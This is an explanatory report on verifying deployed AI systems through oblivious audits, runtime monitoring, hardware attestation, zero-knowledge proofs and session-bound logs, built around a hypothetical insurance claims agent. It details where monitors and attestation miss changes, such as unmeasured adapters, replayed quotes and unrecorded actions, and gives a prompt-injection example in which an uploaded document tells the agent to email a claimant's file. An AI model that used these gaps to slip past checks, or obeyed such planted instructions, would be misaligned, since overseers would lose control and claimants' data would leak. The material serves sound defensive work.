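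The provider therefore can't single out the audited cases, and the auditor learns nothing about the other 1,600. A provider that wants to hide a bias has to falsify decisions across all 2,000 cases, where the auditor has another way to catch it. The auditor includes some canaries, which are cases whose real decisions it already knows from another source. For the claims agent, these could be letters that claimants have already received. If the provider falsifies m of N decisions and the auditor has k canaries, the chance of catching at least one false decision is

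1 − (1 − q × m/N)ᵏ,

where q is the chance that a canary looks like an ordinary case.

On a dataset of criminal defendants, the simulated provider falsified 156 of 2,778 decisions to hide half of a racial gap. With 50 canaries, the auditor would detect this 90% of the time, compared with 68% in an ordinary audit. With five canaries, the rates fall to 21% and 11%. On a dataset of social-media posts with a small gap and one very small group, the detection rate is below 3% even with 50 canaries.

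"Manipulation-proof" is therefore too strong, and the paper presents the method as a proof of concept. The improvement is also less certain than it appears from the figures. The relevant theorem gives a number of false decisions that is enough for the provider to pass reliably, but doesn't prove that the provider would fail with fewer. Under the paper's formula, the margin needed for a reliable pass is larger than the permitted gap in all seven simulated settings. The simulations therefore have the provider erase the whole gap in the oblivious audit but only half of it in the ordinary one, and this difference accounts for most of the rough doubling in detection rates.

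The method also assumes that somebody can make the provider take part, and that the candidate cases resemble the system's real work. The provider knows that an audit is under way, so only the canaries link the stored decisions to what customers receive. Godinot and colleagues tested the method on conventional classifiers. An agent that writes letters and calls tools doesn't produce one fixed answer per case, though its final recommendation on each past claim could go into such a table.

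### Three layers of runtime monitoring

Outside tests only sample an agent's behaviour. Runtime monitoring tracks the system while people use it and requires access to the insurer's machines and records. It can work in three layers.

The configuration layer compares the running system with the certificate by recalculating the hashes of the system prompt, weights and adapters, and reading the current tool list and permissions. The action layer records each tool call and which data the agent read or changed, and raises an alert if, for example, the agent edits a claims record. The outcome layer collects results, including errors that claims handlers correct, complaints from claimants and reported incidents.

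The table shows which layers would catch the changes to the claims agent described earlier.

| Change | Configuration | Actions | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tells the agent to keep settlements near last year's average | Yes, the hash differs | No | Eventually, as settlements fall |
| New adapter | Yes, if the software lists loaded adapters | Unlikely | Only if many recommendations change |
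| Provider compresses the rented model | No | Unlikely | Only if errors rise noticeably |
| Router sends most claims to a cheaper model | Yes, if the insurer runs the router | Yes, if the log names the model | Yes, as errors rise from 2% to 5% |
| New email tool | Yes, the tool list differs | Yes, at the first email | Late, after a disclosure |
| Administrator grants write access | Only if the software reads the database's own permissions | Yes, at the first edit | Late, if at all |
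| Supplier rewrites the repair-cost estimator | No, the name is the same | Perhaps, if estimates jump | Yes, if the estimates are wrong |
| Repair costs rise by a fifth | No | No | Yes |
| Fault that the auditor missed | No | No | Yes, if handlers correct it |

Configuration checks are the fastest way to detect a change. Chauvin and colleagues describe three occasions in 2025 when the chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. A check on the prompt's hash could have flagged each change within minutes, as long as whoever changed the prompt couldn't also switch off the check. But a matching hash doesn't rule out other faults. That same year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, even though the bugs affected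 16% of requests to one model at their peak.

The outcome layer detects common failures sooner than rare ones. The cheaper model behind the router raises the error rate from 2% to 5%, the same change as in the refusal example, so about 585 checked claims should reveal it. An insurer with 20,000 claims a year handles that many in 11 days. If handlers notice only half of the errors, the insurer needs about 1,200 claims, which takes three weeks. Disclosures through the email tool are much rarer, at 20 a year. If one in ten leads to a complaint, the insurer will wait six months on average for the first, whereas a check of the tool list would have found the tool on the first day.

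The action layer can't detect an ability that the agent hasn't used. An agent with write access may go months without editing a record, and its log will look normal, so the dummy-record test remains useful alongside the log.

The reliability of this evidence also depends on who controls the records. The insurer's engineers usually run the configuration checks and the action log, so they can change the system and also edit the evidence of the change. If the model is rented, the provider holds its records and may share none of them. The agent's error rate is based on handlers' corrections, so it will look very low if handlers are too busy to question the agent's recommendations. Complaints are harder for the insurer to suppress because claimants can also take them to a regulator.

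Separate logs kept by different parties make missing entries easier to detect. If the agent's log shows that it read 40 files on Tuesday and the database's own log shows 400, somebody has to explain the difference. Signing each entry can expose later editing, but not an action that nobody recorded. An outside auditor would also need a way to check these logs without reading claimants' medical reports.

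### The lack of validated methods

Researchers have measured how often outside tests detect a change, at least for the changes they tried. There is little comparable evidence for runtime monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes best practices, validated methods and common terminology for monitoring deployed AI as "nascent". The report draws on three workshops in 2025 with over 250 participants and a review of 87 papers.

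Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor, and one reviewed paper warns that the lack of standard metrics can produce misleading measures of performance. Some participants added that different uses need different metrics, which makes it hard to build common tools. For example, two insurers could both report "no significant drift" in their claims agents while measuring different things against different limits.

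The report describes difficulties with each of the three layers. Participants struggled to keep up with vendors' releases and to make sure they could monitor each new feature. Logs from systems spread across many machines are hard to combine into one account of what happened. The correct answers needed to check outputs often arrive late or never. This problem is familiar in insurance, where a settlement dispute can take a year. Each incident database uses its own criteria. Automatic requests for feedback may draw replies only from unhappy users.

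Participants also disagreed or were unsure about who should monitor, how often, and how monitoring differs from an audit. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" A certificate that promises continuous monitoring should specify how often each check happens, such as a configuration check every hour and a review of handlers' corrections every week.

Rao and colleagues collected opinions and published claims but didn't test any monitoring tools, and their literature search stopped in June 2025. Their report is good evidence that practitioners lack agreed methods, but not of how well any particular monitor works. A firm may well have a good monitor that it has never published.

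### What silence from a monitor is worth

Suppose the insurer thinks there is a 30% chance that the agent's refusal rate has fallen from 98% to 95% since the last audit. It runs the 585-prompt test, which detects such a fall 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time, and the test finds nothing. The chance that the rate has fallen is now

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 8%.

That is useful reassurance. But if the test would detect the suspected change only 10% of the time, as with a small rise in a rare failure, the lack of an alarm lowers the chance that the change occurred only from 30% to 29%. The lack of an alarm therefore means little unless the auditor states which changes the monitor could have detected, and how reliably.

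A monitor may also raise no alerts because it has stopped working. The insurer can check for this by having someone outside the engineering team occasionally add a harmless unlisted tool to the agent, without warning, and time how long the alert takes. If no alert arrives, the insurer can't rely on the lack of alerts since the last successful test.

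## Can hardware or cryptography prove that the audited system is the one running?

A hardware-signed report can prove that a particular machine loaded particular software and a particular weight file, provided the hardware is sound. The monitoring described so far can't prove this to an outsider, because the insurer's own engineers run the configuration checks, and comparing answers shows only that behaviour has shifted. However, the signed report rarely covers the whole deployed configuration, and its measurements are usually taken when the machine starts.

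### Trusted execution environments

Whoever controls an ordinary server can read and change anything in its memory. If an administrator swapped the claims agent's weights, no program on the server could reliably report the swap, because the administrator could alter that program too. A cloud company has the same power over the servers it owns.

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, takes this power away from the machine's owner. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes it as a protected part of the processor and memory, shielded even from a compromised operating system. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so anyone who copies it gets unreadable data. Early versions protected a single program and had too little memory for most machine learning. Newer ones, such as Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, protect an entire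 virtual machine, as Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) explain in *Attestable Audits*.

Companies mostly use enclaves to keep data private. Meta, for example, summarises WhatsApp users' messages in enclaves so that it can't read them. For a certificate, integrity matters more, meaning that an enclave's owner can't replace the software inside without changing the evidence that the hardware signs.

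### Remote attestation, step by step

Remote attestation lets a distant party find out what an enclave contains. For example, if the insurer runs the claims agent in an enclave, the auditor's office can check it this way.

1. **Measurement.** As the machine starts, each piece of software hashes the next one before running it. The hardware combines these hashes in a register that software can extend but not overwrite:

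 new register = H(old register ‖ hash of the next component),

 where H is a hash function and ‖ means "followed by". The final value depends on every component and on their order.

2. **Challenge.** The auditor's software, the verifier, sends a long random number that it has never used before, called a nonce.

3. **Signature.** The hardware signs the register and the nonce together, using a private key that no software can read. This signed report is called a quote.

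4. **Comparison.** The verifier accepts the quote only if the signature belongs to a genuine chip, the nonce is the one it just sent, and the register matches an approved value.

5. **Decision.** Somebody acts on the verdict. A common arrangement is to store the model in encrypted form and release the decryption key only to a machine that has passed, so that a machine with the wrong software can't open the weights at all.

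The weights often need an extra measurement step. In the prototype that Schnabl and colleagues built, the large weight file enters the enclave after the machine has started, and a program inside the enclave hashes the file and adds the result to the quote. The hardware therefore measures the weights only indirectly, through that program. If a bug made the program report the wrong hash, the quote's signature would still be valid.

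The auditor could record the approved value on 1 March, but it would stop matching as soon as the insurer installed a security patch. Somebody must approve each patched version and withdraw approval from versions with known flaws. The auditor also needs to know which source code produced the approved value. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave's software and build instructions are published so that anyone can rebuild the software and compare the hashes.

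### Freshness

The nonce prevents the insurer from passing off an old quote as a current one. Without it, the insurer could save a good quote in March, change the software, and send the saved quote whenever the auditor asked. The signature would still be valid and the register would still match.

Verifiers do not always check the nonce. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (Sokolov, 2026) reports this omission in Project Veraison, an open-source reference verifier. The affected parts handle quotes from trusted platform modules (TPMs), security chips that hold signing keys and measurement registers. They checked the signature and the register but not the nonce, so they gave an old quote the verdict "affirming". The verdict also repeated the current session's nonce, so a reader could easily assume that the software had checked it.

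Sokolov, who was testing signed records of AI agents' actions, added the missing nonce comparison and submitted the same quote twice. The quote passed in its own session and failed in a later one. The test used an emulated chip and only one of the two affected schemes; Sokolov found the problem in the other by reading its code. Three other Veraison schemes, including the one for AMD's SEV-SNP, already compared the nonce. Sokolov reported the problem to the project on 28 June 2026. In July a maintainer approved a change that makes the quote's nonce available for checking but doesn't include the rule that compares it.

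Sokolov reports a missing check in reference code but no known breach of a production service. An auditor can test for the same mistake by sending the verifier an old quote and confirming that the verifier rejects it.

### The gap between checking and use

A fresh quote can describe an old state of the system. Suppose the claims agent's server starts at 8:00 and passes the auditor's check at 8:01. At 11:00 an engineer loads an adapter through an ordinary feature of the serving software, and at 14:00 the agent uses it to assess a claim. If the auditor sends a new challenge at 15:00, the hardware will sign the new nonce together with the register value from 8:00, because nothing has extended the register since. The signature, nonce and register value will all pass the auditor's check, even though the adapter was loaded after the register was last extended.

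Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Sokolov cites earlier work on devices that measure themselves unattended, in which researchers added specific defences against it. AI servers normally have this problem. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation of the company's graphics processors (GPUs) as "typically a one-time startup event", which adds no delay to individual requests.

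The insurer has three ways to narrow the gap. It can run serving software that refuses adapters. It can use software that extends the register with a hash of every adapter, prompt and tool list before loading it, so the quote at 15:00 would no longer match. Or it can produce signed evidence for each answer. All three depend on the auditor having read the serving software closely enough to find every way new data can change the agent's behaviour. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) draws a similar lesson from a real system: developers must measure critical data and never trust unmeasured data.

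Even careful software can't measure everything on which the claims agent depends.

| Part of the agent | Can the server's quote cover it? | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Approved software hashes the file as it loads it |
| Adapters | Yes | The software refuses them or measures each one |
| System prompt | Yes | The software measures the final text, including anything inserted into the template |
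| Tool list | Yes | The software accepts only a measured list |
| Code of the repair-cost estimator | Not from this server | The supplier would have to run it in an enclave too |
| Permissions in the claims database | No | The auditor still needs the dummy-record test |
| Past claims | Hardly | The records change whenever a handler closes a case |
| Router outside the enclave | No | The sender encrypts each claim for the attested enclave |

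The router needs a different safeguard because it may send only a quarter of the claims to the genuine, correctly measured enclave. Encryption can prevent it from diverting the rest to another machine. The enclave creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key and includes the public key in its quote. If the claims handler's software encrypts a claim with that public key, only the enclave can read it. This safeguard fails if the insurer controls the handler's software and has it encrypt some claims for another machine.

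### Attestable Audits

Schnabl and colleagues use the same key exchange to connect an audit to later use. Their protocol has three steps, and each uses a new enclave.

**Preparation** is optional. The developer checks the enclave's quote and sends the enclave an encrypted model. The enclave compresses the model, hashes both versions, and signs a statement that the compressed one came from the original. It publishes the statement in a transparency log, a public record that lets people check later which statements existed.

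During the audit, the developer uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads encrypted test questions and the code that marks the answers. Neither sees the other's files. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a restricted area that keeps the test code from interfering with the rest of the software. It then publishes a single score and a signed statement that links the score to the hashes of the model and the test.

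**Inference.** A new enclave downloads the earlier statements and loads the model, but shuts down if the model's hash differs from the audited one. The user sends an encrypted prompt and receives the answer with a signed statement covering

(hash of the model, prompt, answer, audit score).

If the insurer used this for the claims agent, each recommendation would come with evidence of which model wrote it and how that model had scored. A claimant who disputed a settlement could give that evidence to a regulator. The enclave restarts for each session and checks the model each time, so somebody would have much less time to change the model unnoticed than on a server that runs for months.

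The statement covers the text that enters and leaves the model. If the repair-cost estimator returns a wrong figure, that figure enters the prompt, and the statement will correctly record that the model answered a prompt containing it. The design also removes all memory between sessions for privacy, so the insurer would have to include any earlier corrections in the prompt.

The paper's protocol listings have gaps that anyone building the system would need to fill. They omit protection against replay. In the listing for the audit step, the enclave signs the hashes of the model and the test but not the score, although the text says the statement binds all three. A real system must also sign the score, or somebody could attach a different score to a valid signature.

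Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could audit the compressed model and deploy the original, treating the audit as an approximation. The signed statement proves that the compressed model came from the original, but it provides no evidence that the two behave alike. Compression can change a model's output when the choice is close, so auditing the version that customers will use is safer.

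### Results, speed and cost of the prototype

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The enclaves used ordinary processors (CPUs), so the researchers compressed the model's weights to 4 bits. They compared the enclave with ordinary CPUs outside an enclave and with a GPU that ran the model at 16 bits. They used 500 prompts for each of three tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (writing short summaries), and ToxicChat (messages that may provoke offensive answers).

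| Measure | Enclave, 4 cores | CPU, 4 cores | CPU, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries (1 = identical) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The enclave seems to have had little effect on the answers. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the small differences between the enclave and the two CPU set-ups to random word choice. The GPU version was 7.5 percentage points more accurate than the enclave on MMLU, which they attribute to its higher precision and longer input limit. The toxicity scores of the enclave and the GPU version differ by about one answer in 500.

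The paper states the enclave's cost as 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but by its own prices the ratio is about 48 ($5.80 divided by $0.12). The 21.7 figure matches the ratio for an ordinary CPU ($2.61 divided by $0.12).

Most of the extra cost comes from running the model without a GPU. The model ran about 10% slower in the enclave than on four ordinary CPU cores. Each token cost 2.2 times as much, mainly because the enclave can't share cores with the rest of the system, so Schnabl and colleagues had to rent a machine twice as large.

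Suppose each of the insurer's 20,000 yearly recommendations is 500 tokens long. Excluding the time needed to read the claim files, each recommendation would take about four and a half minutes in the enclave and two and a half seconds on the GPU. The yearly cost would be $580 instead of $12. An insurer could afford that and might tolerate the delay, but it would also have to rely on a compressed 8-billion-weight model for its recommendations.

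### Confidential GPUs in 2026

GPUs with built-in enclaves remove much of this penalty. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on such GPUs to have an overhead as small as 5 times, but noted in 2025 that one enclave couldn't span several GPUs. NVIDIA now advertises enclaves that span up to eight of its Blackwell GPUs and, by its own figures, run at 98% of normal performance at best.

In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report more detailed measurements by Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels. McCann-Sayles and Verma's company, Tinfoil, provided the confidential-computing platform, so it has an interest in the result too. The largest model tested was GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion weights and ran on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. The enclave added 6.7% to its running time in ordinary use and 11.1% in another configuration. At a 7% overhead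 and the same hourly price, work that costs $0.12 on an ordinary GPU would cost about $0.13.

The overhead rose to between 33% and 38% when Pour Demain attached a tool for inspecting the model's internal activity, as a white-box auditor might. The GPU computes at nearly full speed inside an enclave, but its traffic with the CPU slows down because both sides have to encrypt it. In ordinary use, the software records the hundreds of operations needed for one token and replays them with a single instruction. The inspection tool can't copy out the model's activity during a replay, so the CPU has to issue every operation separately over the encrypted link. With recording turned off and no tool attached, the overhead was still 33.1%, so the tool's own code adds little.

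*LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey, reports that CPU enclaves can't move data from memory fast enough for models as large as 70 billion weights, so these models need GPU enclaves, even though the hardware is more expensive. It also describes PipeLLM, a system that predicts which data the GPU will need next and encrypts it in advance. For many providers, computing overhead is therefore no longer a strong reason to avoid enclaves, although the figures from NVIDIA and Tinfoil need independent confirmation.

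### The Gemini pilot

In August 2026, AVERI, an auditing institute led by Miles Brundage, published a report on an enclave test of a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The test addressed a confidentiality problem for both sides of an audit. An evaluator who sends questions through a company's normal service reveals them to the company, which could later train on them, and the company almost never hands over its weights.

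*Double Blind Evals* (2026), the joint technical report by Andrew Trask of the non-profit OpenMined and 29 co-authors, describes the procedure. One party rents the enclave, which gives that party no special privilege except the ability to turn the enclave off. The enclave produces a signed hash of its software. Each party then uploads its code and private files and approves the code that will run. Google supplied the model, and AVERI supplied test prompts from an unreleased part of MLCommons' AILuminate safety test. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers, according to MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see*. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own prompts.

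Each side also had to approve code that it couldn't fully read, because the other side's code contained trade secrets. The proposed solution lets each side hide sensitive code, but hidden code may call only functions on an agreed list, none of which can reach the network. Google couldn't rewrite all of Gemini's code in this form, so AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect some of it. MINT Research adds that nobody outside Google can rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, and that Google's own services sign and verify the attestation. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google for part of the evidence, although the evidence was meant to make that unnecessary.

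The pilot did not check whether the model deployed later was the one tested. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) of Google DeepMind claim that the method keeps the weights and prompts confidential. They do not claim that customers receive the tested model, and MINT Research describes no check of the public Gemini service either. A signed hash could identify the weights inside the enclave, but an outsider would have no hash from the public service to compare it with. Google would have to serve customers from attested machines and show that those machines had loaded the same weights.

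AVERI gave its findings to Google in confidence and published no safety score. The pilot is still an advance on its 2024 forerunner, which used the old public model GPT-2 and public data in place of a confidential model and data. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes that earlier evaluation. According to MINT Research, the technical report puts the computing overhead below 5%, based on NVIDIA's figures, and identifies legal agreements and code review as the main expense. That expense could recur whenever the model's code changes, which would be a heavy burden for proposals, such as *Auditor in a box*, to run recurring audits inside enclaves.

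### Trust in hardware makers

Trusting any quote requires trusting the company that made the chip. NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each Blackwell GPU during manufacture and says that no software can read it. The verifier has to trust that NVIDIA kept no copy and that nobody can extract the key. Anyone who obtained the key could sign any register value, and the verifier would accept it as coming from a genuine chip.

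Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks in which researchers broke enclaves by inferring secrets from side channels (indirect clues, such as patterns in encrypted memory), sending malicious interrupts to a protected virtual machine, or making two memory addresses refer to the same place. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws, and verifiers can then reject the old versions. But enclaves mainly protect a customer against a dishonest host, and when an enclave supports an audit certificate, the host may be the audited firm. The insurer could have physical access to the server for years and a financial reason to tamper with it.

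Independent reviews may not cover the chip. The security firm NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days examining Google's Private AI Compute, a service that runs AI models in protected machines, but the review did not cover the underlying platform, which is based on AMD's SEV-SNP. Even if such a review finds no problems, it still relies on AMD's assurances. Amazon has an even more central role in Schnabl and colleagues' prototype because it makes the enclave technology and runs the data centre.

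They suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so each reader can choose which attestation to trust. This makes a false result harder to produce but leaks more likely. Suppose each of two technologies has an independent 5% chance of a serious flaw. The chance that both are flawed is only 0.25%, but the chance that at least one is flawed is 9.75%, and a single flawed one is enough to expose the weights or the test questions.

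### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

Cryptography can also identify a model without relying on a chip maker. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing why. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) explains its use with the example of an insurer that wants to keep its claims model secret.

During the audit, the insurer publishes a commitment, c, to its weights, W, of the kind that Godinot and colleagues use for stored decisions. It works like a hash with a secret random number, r, mixed in. When the model receives a claim, x, and produces an answer, y, the insurer also supplies a proof of this statement:

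There are some W and r such that Commit(W; r) = c and Model(W, x) = y.

The claimant's software can check the proof without seeing W or r. If the insurer had used a cheaper model or added an adapter, it could not practically construct a valid proof unless the altered model happened to give the same answer as the certified one. The proof covers this answer rather than the machine's state that morning, so there is no gap between checking and use. Like the enclave's statement, the proof doesn't cover the database permissions or the code of outside tools. The insurer could also still give some claimants an answer with no proof.

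Such a proof is difficult to produce because it has to account for every multiplication the model performs. A model with 8 billion weights performs roughly 8 billion for each token, or about 4 trillion for a 500-token recommendation. Most proof systems also work with whole numbers, so the insurer would usually have to convert the weights first, which is another form of compression. If the software chooses words at random, the proof must also cover how it made each choice. Otherwise, the insurer could keep generating answers until it got one it liked.

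Schnabl and colleagues describe an earlier zero-knowledge system as "orders of magnitude slower" than their enclave. That comparison dates from 2025 and gives no exact figure, so it doesn't show how large a model today's proofs could handle. But their enclave produced fewer than two tokens per second, so a method a hundred times slower would take more than seven hours for one 500-token recommendation. An enclave is therefore the more realistic choice for the claims agent, unless proofs have become far faster. Proofs suit small models better, such as one that scores a claim for fraud and returns a single number.

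| | Attestation at launch | Attestable Audits | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it proves | A machine loaded approved software | The audited model gave this answer to this prompt | The committed model gives this answer to this input |
| Main trust | Chip maker, approved software, verifier | The same | The cryptography and the proof software |
| Cost | About 2–11% extra on GPUs in ordinary use | About 48 times a GPU's price in the CPU prototype | Far higher than an enclave's, as of 2025 |
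| Change after launch | Missed unless the software measures it | Caught if it alters the loaded model | Caught if it alters the model's computation |

### Proof of identity and proof of safety

None of this evidence shows that the model is good, and neither does a matching hash. If Llama gives toxic answers to 2.4% of test messages, the enclave will sign that score just as it would sign a score of 0%. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) likewise says that, for software that helps assess grant applications, attestation can let outsiders verify part of the process but doesn't prove that the evaluation is fair or scientifically correct.

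Signing the test code and questions still helps because it prevents a developer from inventing a score or swapping in an easier test. But Luck and colleagues warn that certified properties may not hold on new data, even when cryptography proves that the model is unchanged.

A certificate for the claims agent should therefore report the two kinds of evidence separately. The identity entry would give the time of the last valid quote, the parts it measured and the chip maker whose signature it relies on. The safety entry would give the test, its date and the error rate. Hourly quotes would keep the identity entry current, but the safety entry would still depend on the 4,000 claims that the auditor tested in March.

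## Can verification be tied to each session of use?

A verifier can tie evidence to a single session, so that a good result from Monday can't be used as evidence for Tuesday's work. This is called session-bound verification. Researchers have built and tested most of its parts, but mainly with simulated tools, emulated chips or small local set-ups. Unlike a start-up check, it can show what was running when the agent handled a particular claim. Showing that every claim had such a session is harder and can't be done with cryptography alone.

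### One session of the claims agent

At 10:00 on 2 June, a claims handler opens claim 4471 and asks the agent for a recommendation. The auditor's verifier sends the agent's enclave a new random number. The enclave replies with a hardware-signed remote attestation quote that covers this number, the hashes of the weights and system prompt, and a statement that no adapter is loaded. The software has to repeat these measurements for each session because those taken at start-up that morning may be out of date.

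The quote also covers an opening record, which names the certificate, lists the five permitted tools, limits the agent to the data needed for claim 4471 and sets an expiry time of 10:30. The verifier keeps a copy.

From then on, a separate recorder inside the enclave signs an entry for every action, using a key that the agent can't read. Each entry includes a hash that depends on everything before it:

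h₀ = H(opening record)

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ actionᵢ)

The agent looks up the policy, reads a garage's invoice, estimates the repair cost and drafts a letter. If somebody later deletes the invoice entry, the entries after it no longer match. Deleting the letter entry is easier to hide because it is the last one, so the other three still form a valid chain. A signed closing record would reveal the deletion because it includes the number of actions, four, and the final hash, h₄. It also includes the reason the session ended.

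| Element | Change it exposes | Change it misses |
|---|---|---|
| New random number | An old quote replayed after a change | Anything after the reply |
| Measured weights, adapters and prompt | A replaced model, a new adapter, an edited prompt | New code in another company's tool |
| Permitted tools | A new email tool, once the agent calls it | Wider permissions in the claims database |
| Expiry time | A session left running after the certificate has lapsed | A change before the expiry time |
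| Linked, signed actions | An edited, deleted or reordered entry | An action that the recorder never saw |
| Closing record | Entries cut off the end | A session that nobody opened |

The expiry time limits how long a session can rely on old evidence. If the evidence expires at 10:30 and the auditor suspends the certificate at 10:10, the session can continue for at most 20 more minutes. A shorter expiry time reduces this delay but requires measuring the system more often, and each measurement takes longer for larger models.

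### If someone adds a tool mid-session

At 10:12, while claim 4471 is still open, an engineer connects an email tool to the agent. The opening record still lists five tools and the quote is still valid, so what happens next depends on the software between the agent and its tools.

If this software enforces the list, it refuses the agent's first attempt to send an email, and the recorder signs an entry for the blocked call. If it only keeps a log, the email goes out and the verifier later finds an entry for an unlisted tool. The verifier can then reject the session, but a stranger may already have the claimant's medical details. If the agent never uses the tool, the tool won't appear in the log unless the software also records changes to the tool list.

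An engineer could also bypass the list by changing a permitted tool. If they modified the letter drafter to send letters as well, the log would still show an ordinary call to the letter drafter. Detecting this change requires the opening record to include a hash of each tool's code as well as its name.

If the insurer has a good reason to add the email tool, it should close the session, approve the new list and open another session with a new random number. The evidence for the new session would be genuine, but under the trigger rule described earlier, adding the email tool suspends the findings on reach and data handling. The verifier therefore has to check the signatures and also compare each opening record with the certificate's current status.

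### Binding permissions to a task and evidence to an action

Somebody has to decide which tools go on the permitted list. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, propose a Machine Identity Governance Taxonomy for managing the accounts and credentials that AI systems use. They say that organisations need to be able to determine, for each task, which tools the agent needs, which data it may process, and whether the two together stay within the task's scope. They also describe just-in-time access, in which a system grants a right when a task needs it and withdraws it when the task ends. The claims agent, for example, would have the right to read claim 4471 only while that session was open.

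Kurtz and Krawiecka also warn that a series of individually authorised steps can produce a result nobody approved, and that an agent's memory can carry data and access from one session into another. If the claims agent remembers each file it reads, 50 properly limited sessions could leave it with details of 50 claimants. The opening record should therefore state what memory, if any, the agent starts with. The taxonomy is a conceptual framework, so it can help an insurer write its list but doesn't show how well any mechanism would enforce that list.

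Some actions need stricter conditions than a place on the list. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, would let an agent plan freely but give it no power to carry out designated high-risk actions by itself. Suppose the insurer lets the claims agent pay small settlements. The agent would first declare that it wants to pay claim 4471, and a central service would issue a random identifier for that payment. The agent would then collect a signed statement from each of three sources:

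- the policy system, that the policy was in force on the day of the accident;
- the fraud system, that the claim has passed its checks;
- the claims handler, that the amount is approved.

Each statement contains the identifier and an expiry time. The central service checks the signatures, identifier and expiry times, confirms that no statement is missing, and applies a fixed rule. It refuses the payment unless everything is in order. A statement collected for claim 4471 can't authorise payment of claim 4472, because the identifiers wouldn't match. The insurer could also require a signed statement from the auditor that the certificate is still valid, so that suspending the certificate would soon stop payments.

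A statement can become outdated between checking and use. If it is valid for five minutes and the customer's policy ends after three, the payment can still go through. The central service also can't verify that a signed statement is true, or detect when the agent has split a harmful plan into steps that each meet the rules. It doesn't require the identity of the model that collected the statements, so this design alone wouldn't reveal a replaced model. Salfeld-Nebgen provides proof-of-concept code and worked examples on software releases and medical prescriptions, but no measured experiment.

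### Binding an outcome to a machine's state

An action log can be intact and still come from the wrong system, because the software that writes it may have changed too. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) addresses this by putting a hash of the action's outcome into the hardware quote. The chip signs this hash and the verifier's random number together with its measurement registers, one of which holds a measurement of the model. Someone who changes the outcome later can't reuse the quote.

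Sokolov tested four cases. When the registers were as expected and the random number was new, the result was "attested". When Sokolov changed the register that represented the model, the result was "contested", meaning that the signature was valid but the machine's state was wrong. When an old quote was sent in reply to a new random number, the result was "expired". When Sokolov paired a false outcome with the genuine quote, the check failed.

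The experiment worked as designed, but it used substitutes for every important part: a software emulator for the chip, a synthetic action record, a made-up digest for the model and a minimal program for the full verifier. It shows that the steps fit together, but Sokolov says explicitly that it provides no hardware-rooted guarantee.

The separate verdicts would be useful to an auditor. Sokolov also grades whether somebody authorised the action, so a claim could be both "authorised" and "contested" if the handler approved the payment but the model wasn't the certified one. However, the pairing of outcome and state doesn't by itself prove that the measured model generated the outcome, because the chip signs whatever outcome hash the software supplies.

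### Checking every step of a run

The published design closest to the whole claims-agent session is probably *KNOX*, which Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) built for regulators who want to test AI systems before release. Before the agent receives any outside text, a planning model uses the user's request to predict the exact sequence of tool calls. KNOX puts this sequence in a manifest, along with the applicable privacy laws, the permitted system calls (requests to the operating system, such as opening a file) and the conditions for stopping.

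A monitor inside the enclave then compares each call with the manifest and allows it only if the tool, its inputs and its position in the sequence all match. The monitor records each decision in a hash-linked graph, and a single hardware quote covers the graph when the run ends. If an uploaded document contains an instruction to email another claimant's file to a stranger, the monitor blocks that call because it isn't in the manifest.

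Duddu and colleagues ran this on real hardware, an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU with enclaves, but simulated the tools. They took 333 tools from an existing test of hidden instructions and turned them into functions that return placeholder answers. They tried three small open models as the agent, from Meta, Google and Mistral. The tests used 400 cases, half of which the monitor was supposed to block, and 150 for the privacy-law check.

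| Check | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Exact match with the plan | All correct |
| System calls | Comparison with a permitted list | All correct |
| Stopping conditions | Fixed rule | All correct |
| Privacy law | A language model judges each disclosure | Blocked 82–100% of improper disclosures; allowed 90–96% of proper ones |

The perfect scores mainly show that the code works, because a monitor that requires an exact match will block any call that differs. The privacy check, which requires judgement, did worse. It let through nearly one in five improper disclosures when Google's Gemma was the agent.

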